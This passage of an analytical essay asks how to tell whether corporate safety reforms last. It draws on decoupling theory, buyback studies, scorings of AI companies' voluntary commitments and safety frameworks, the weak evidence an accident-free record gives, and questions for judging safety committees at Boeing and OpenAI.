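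OpenAI, which faces the same competitors, still has a rule in its older framework to halt development at the highest risk level. Google's change is easier to judge because its ban did not depend on an uncertain measurement or a safeguard that nobody could build. The company could have kept the ban just by declining the work.

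## How to tell lasting reform from repair of a reputation

Anyone could compare Google's AI principles before and after February 2025 and see that the weapons ban was gone. Most safety reforms are harder to judge, because the company keeps the committee or policy and outsiders have to work out whether it still affects decisions. Researchers have studied this problem in other kinds of corporate promises, some of which are much easier to check.

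### Promises made for an audience

Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a company sets up a safety department because it would look negligent without one. Strictly enforcing the formal rules would expose where they don't fit the work, so managers let the work depart from the rules and keep inspections superficial. Boards and government agencies tend to accept the structure at face value because that is more comfortable than inspecting it.

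Meyer and Rowan also described promises of reform as a partial solution for an organisation whose structure doesn't match its work. With such promises, people can see the present as unworkable but expect the future to be better. Meyer and Rowan did not regard all this as fraud, since employees who believe in a structure may work hard to make things go well. Their argument is theoretical, with examples from schools and hospitals, so it can't show how common empty structures are.

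In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied disaster plans, including plans for surviving a nuclear war and cleaning up huge oil spills. The planners had little relevant experience, and Clarke argued that their "fantasy documents" served mainly to persuade people that experts had the danger under control. An AI company's plan for a catastrophic model has the same weakness, because there is no earlier case to compare it with. A realistic drill is probably the best available check.

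Share buybacks allow a more precise test. A company's board approves a plan to buy back a stated number of its own shares, which investors usually welcome, but the plan doesn't oblige the company to buy any. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, they bought only 9 per cent of the shares available under a plan. Plans ran for several years, so the totals were higher, and companies had bought about 43 per cent of the shares on average under plans from the previous ten years.

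Companies carried out less of their plans when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by also chairing it or having been there longer than most directors. They also did less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not followed through. These effects were statistically significant but small. An increase of about one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with a 0.4 percentage point fall in the yearly figure. A powerful chief executive is therefore a reason to look more closely at a promise, but a poor predictor of whether the company will keep it.

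Companies in which pension funds and other institutions held larger stakes carried out less of their plans, even though these investors had money at risk and could count the shares.

Studies of executive pay found similar results. Westphal and Zajac reported that 54 per cent of the long-term incentive plans companies had adopted, supposedly to align chief executives' pay with shareholders' interests, never granted any shares. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later ones were more likely to be seeking respectability. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), which studied more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that investors rewarded companies even for plans they didn't use. Adopting a plan in name only also deterred more substantial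 reforms. If safety works the same way, a committee with no influence could be worse than no committee, because it relieves the pressure to create a better one.

A company can fail to keep a promise it made sincerely. In *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry said that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never intend to make, but that this is rare. A company may plan to buy shares and then need the money for something else, and a safety budget can disappear for the same reason.

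### Scoring AI companies' promises

Sixteen AI companies, most of them in 2023, made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. The point for empowering trust and safety teams required evidence that the team had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

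A company scored zero on an item if the researchers found no public evidence, so it may have kept some promises privately. It could also earn points by describing a practice that its staff seldom followed. The commitments were vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the items.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that existed against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure what a company has promised,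 so its practice could be much better or worse.

Companies also change their promises without clearly saying so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. When companies published their own accounts of a revision, those accounts did not identify 64 per cent of the important changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as identifying the change. Companies left out 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind dropped a "2x" figure from its threshold for AI accelerating research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

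Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks are shrinking. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all the changes. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

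The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave none higher than a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or anything OpenAI did afterwards.

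### What a clean record proves

A company accused of letting a reform decay often replies that it has had no accidents since. When accidents are rare, this is weak evidence that the reform has lasted.

Suppose a company has one serious accident every ten years on average, so the yearly rate λ is 0.1, and that accidents happen independently of each other. Divide a period of t years into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval without an accident is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

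P(no accident in t years) = e^(−λt)

A company that had improved nothing would still have a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, of going five years without an incident.

To reject the old accident rate at the usual 95 per cent level, the quiet period has to be so long that it would happen at most 5 per cent of the time without any improvement:

e^(−0.1t) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / 0.1 ≈ 30 years

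Boeing has had three chief executives since 2019, so thirty years is far too long to wait for an answer.

Even a very good reform would usually fail this test. If it halved the accident rate, the chance of 30 quiet years would be only 22 per cent. The chance of five quiet years would be 78 per cent with the reform and 61 per cent without it, so a five-year run without an accident should make us only slightly more confident that the reform works.

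In practice, the problem is usually worse, because nobody knows the old incident rate exactly and the amount of risky activity changes. Cruise had few cars on the road in 2024, so another serious robotaxi crash was unlikely.

When a problem is more frequent, investigators can tell much sooner whether its rate has fallen. If there used to be ten cases a year of mechanics removing parts without recording it, less than four months without a case would be enough to reject the old rate. But this only works if somebody would still notice and report each case.

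### Six questions to ask sooner

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop work is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. It also asks who pays the people doing the checking and who can dismiss them. The table applies these and several other questions to two board committees, one that Boeing created after the 737 MAX crashes and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

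| Question | Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Has it stopped something profitable? | Unclear | It asked for two delays, according to its chair; their cost is unknown |
| Who can abolish it? | Apparently the board; any outside protection is unclear | Abolishing it would break commitments to two states |
| Are its budget and staff public? | Unclear | No known staff of its own as of September 2026; budget unknown |
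| Can outsiders check it? | Partly: an expert panel reviewed Boeing's safety culture, but the committee's own influence is unclear | Partly: its chair testified under oath, but the contract giving it an approval right is private |
| Can staff report problems without penalty? | Many feared retaliation when the panel interviewed them; the position now is unclear | Disputed since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers |
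| Has it outlived its founders? | It survived a change of chief executive in 2020, but the new one had been on the board that created it | Not tested, because Sam Altman still runs the company |

The evidence that Boeing's committee lasts is stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's, but Boeing's might have survived because it never obstructed anyone. There is better evidence that OpenAI's committee matters, though nobody knows how Altman's successor would treat it.

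A company that knows the questions can prepare for them. To make its safety committee look effective, it could let the committee delay a product that was already late, or have managers submit a plan they expect the committee to reject. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a high number of stops can mean either that the checkers are alert or that the work reaching them is poor. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It would also help to know what each delay cost the company.

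Legal protection can preserve a committee's name while the company replaces its members or narrows its remit. OpenAI, for example, could interpret "safety and security" more narrowly. Strong powers also achieve little if a body won't use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

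Staff numbers and budgets are harder to dispute, and NASA's showed the decline in Shuttle oversight years before the Columbia accident. But a company can move existing engineers into a department with "safety" in its name and report a larger team. The figures are meaningful only if the company also reports what those people do and how much work they have to check. If a team of 20 has to oversee twice as many aircraft as before, it has half as many people per aircraft.

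If a company chooses its own outside inspector and limits what the inspector can see, the inspection can become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described. Companies can also disclose less. Transparency about the large models that underlie many AI products declined in 2025 after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Even an honest audit may miss serious safety problems. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) describes a shipping company that exceeded its legal requirements in several ways. Audits of one ship's safety management system repeatedly found only minor issues before the ship hit a highway bridge.

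Surveys of staff have a similar weakness. Strauch also describes research on an offshore drilling platform where workers had filled in a safety questionnaire before an accident. Investigators and later interviews showed that people followed procedures and reported incidents far less than the answers had suggested. The workers may not have been lying, because people who grow used to a hazard can stop noticing it.

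The number of reports that employees file is hard to interpret, since a low number can mean that the workplace is safe or that employees are afraid to report. A company could also delay retaliation, for example by passing over a critic for promotion a year later. A better check would be to track employees for two or three years after they raise serious concerns and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. This would require confidential personnel records, so a regulator or independent monitor would probably have to do it.

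A founder can make a reform look durable by choosing a loyal successor. The strongest evidence that a reform lasts would come from an outsider who took over during a bad financial year, had the power to weaken the reform, and left it alone.

### Why failures are easier to find

The best-documented reforms are disproportionately the ones that failed, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a company's failed reform after an accident but write no report when a reform prevents one.

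Suppose 100 companies adopt the same reform and half of them let it decay. Over the next five years, 10 per cent of the companies that kept the reform have a serious accident, as do 30 per cent of those that let it decay. Investigators examine those 20 companies and find a decayed reform at 15 of them. Anyone who read only their reports would conclude that three-quarters of such reforms decay, when the true figure is half, and would miss the 35 companies that let the reform decay but had no serious accident.

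Investigators may also give too much weight to what they find. Strauch, who worked at the NTSB, quotes a complaint that it had become "convenient" for investigators to add up a company's failings and conclude that its safety culture was inadequate. To know whether a lapse helped cause an accident, we need to know how common that lapse is at companies that haven't had an accident. The NTSB's findings at Boeing's Renton factory would mean something different if every aircraft factory had workers who couldn't explain a safety management system.

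Famous successes can make safety reforms look more effective than they are. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the Navy's SUBSAFE programme because SUBSAFE had an exceptional record. Other programmes may have had similar rules and worse results without attracting attention.

Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing whom to study before they know the outcomes. Wang and colleagues did so when they scored every company that had signed the White House commitments. A study of safety committees could list every large company that created one in 2027, then check all of them again in 2030 and 2035, whether or not anything had gone wrong.
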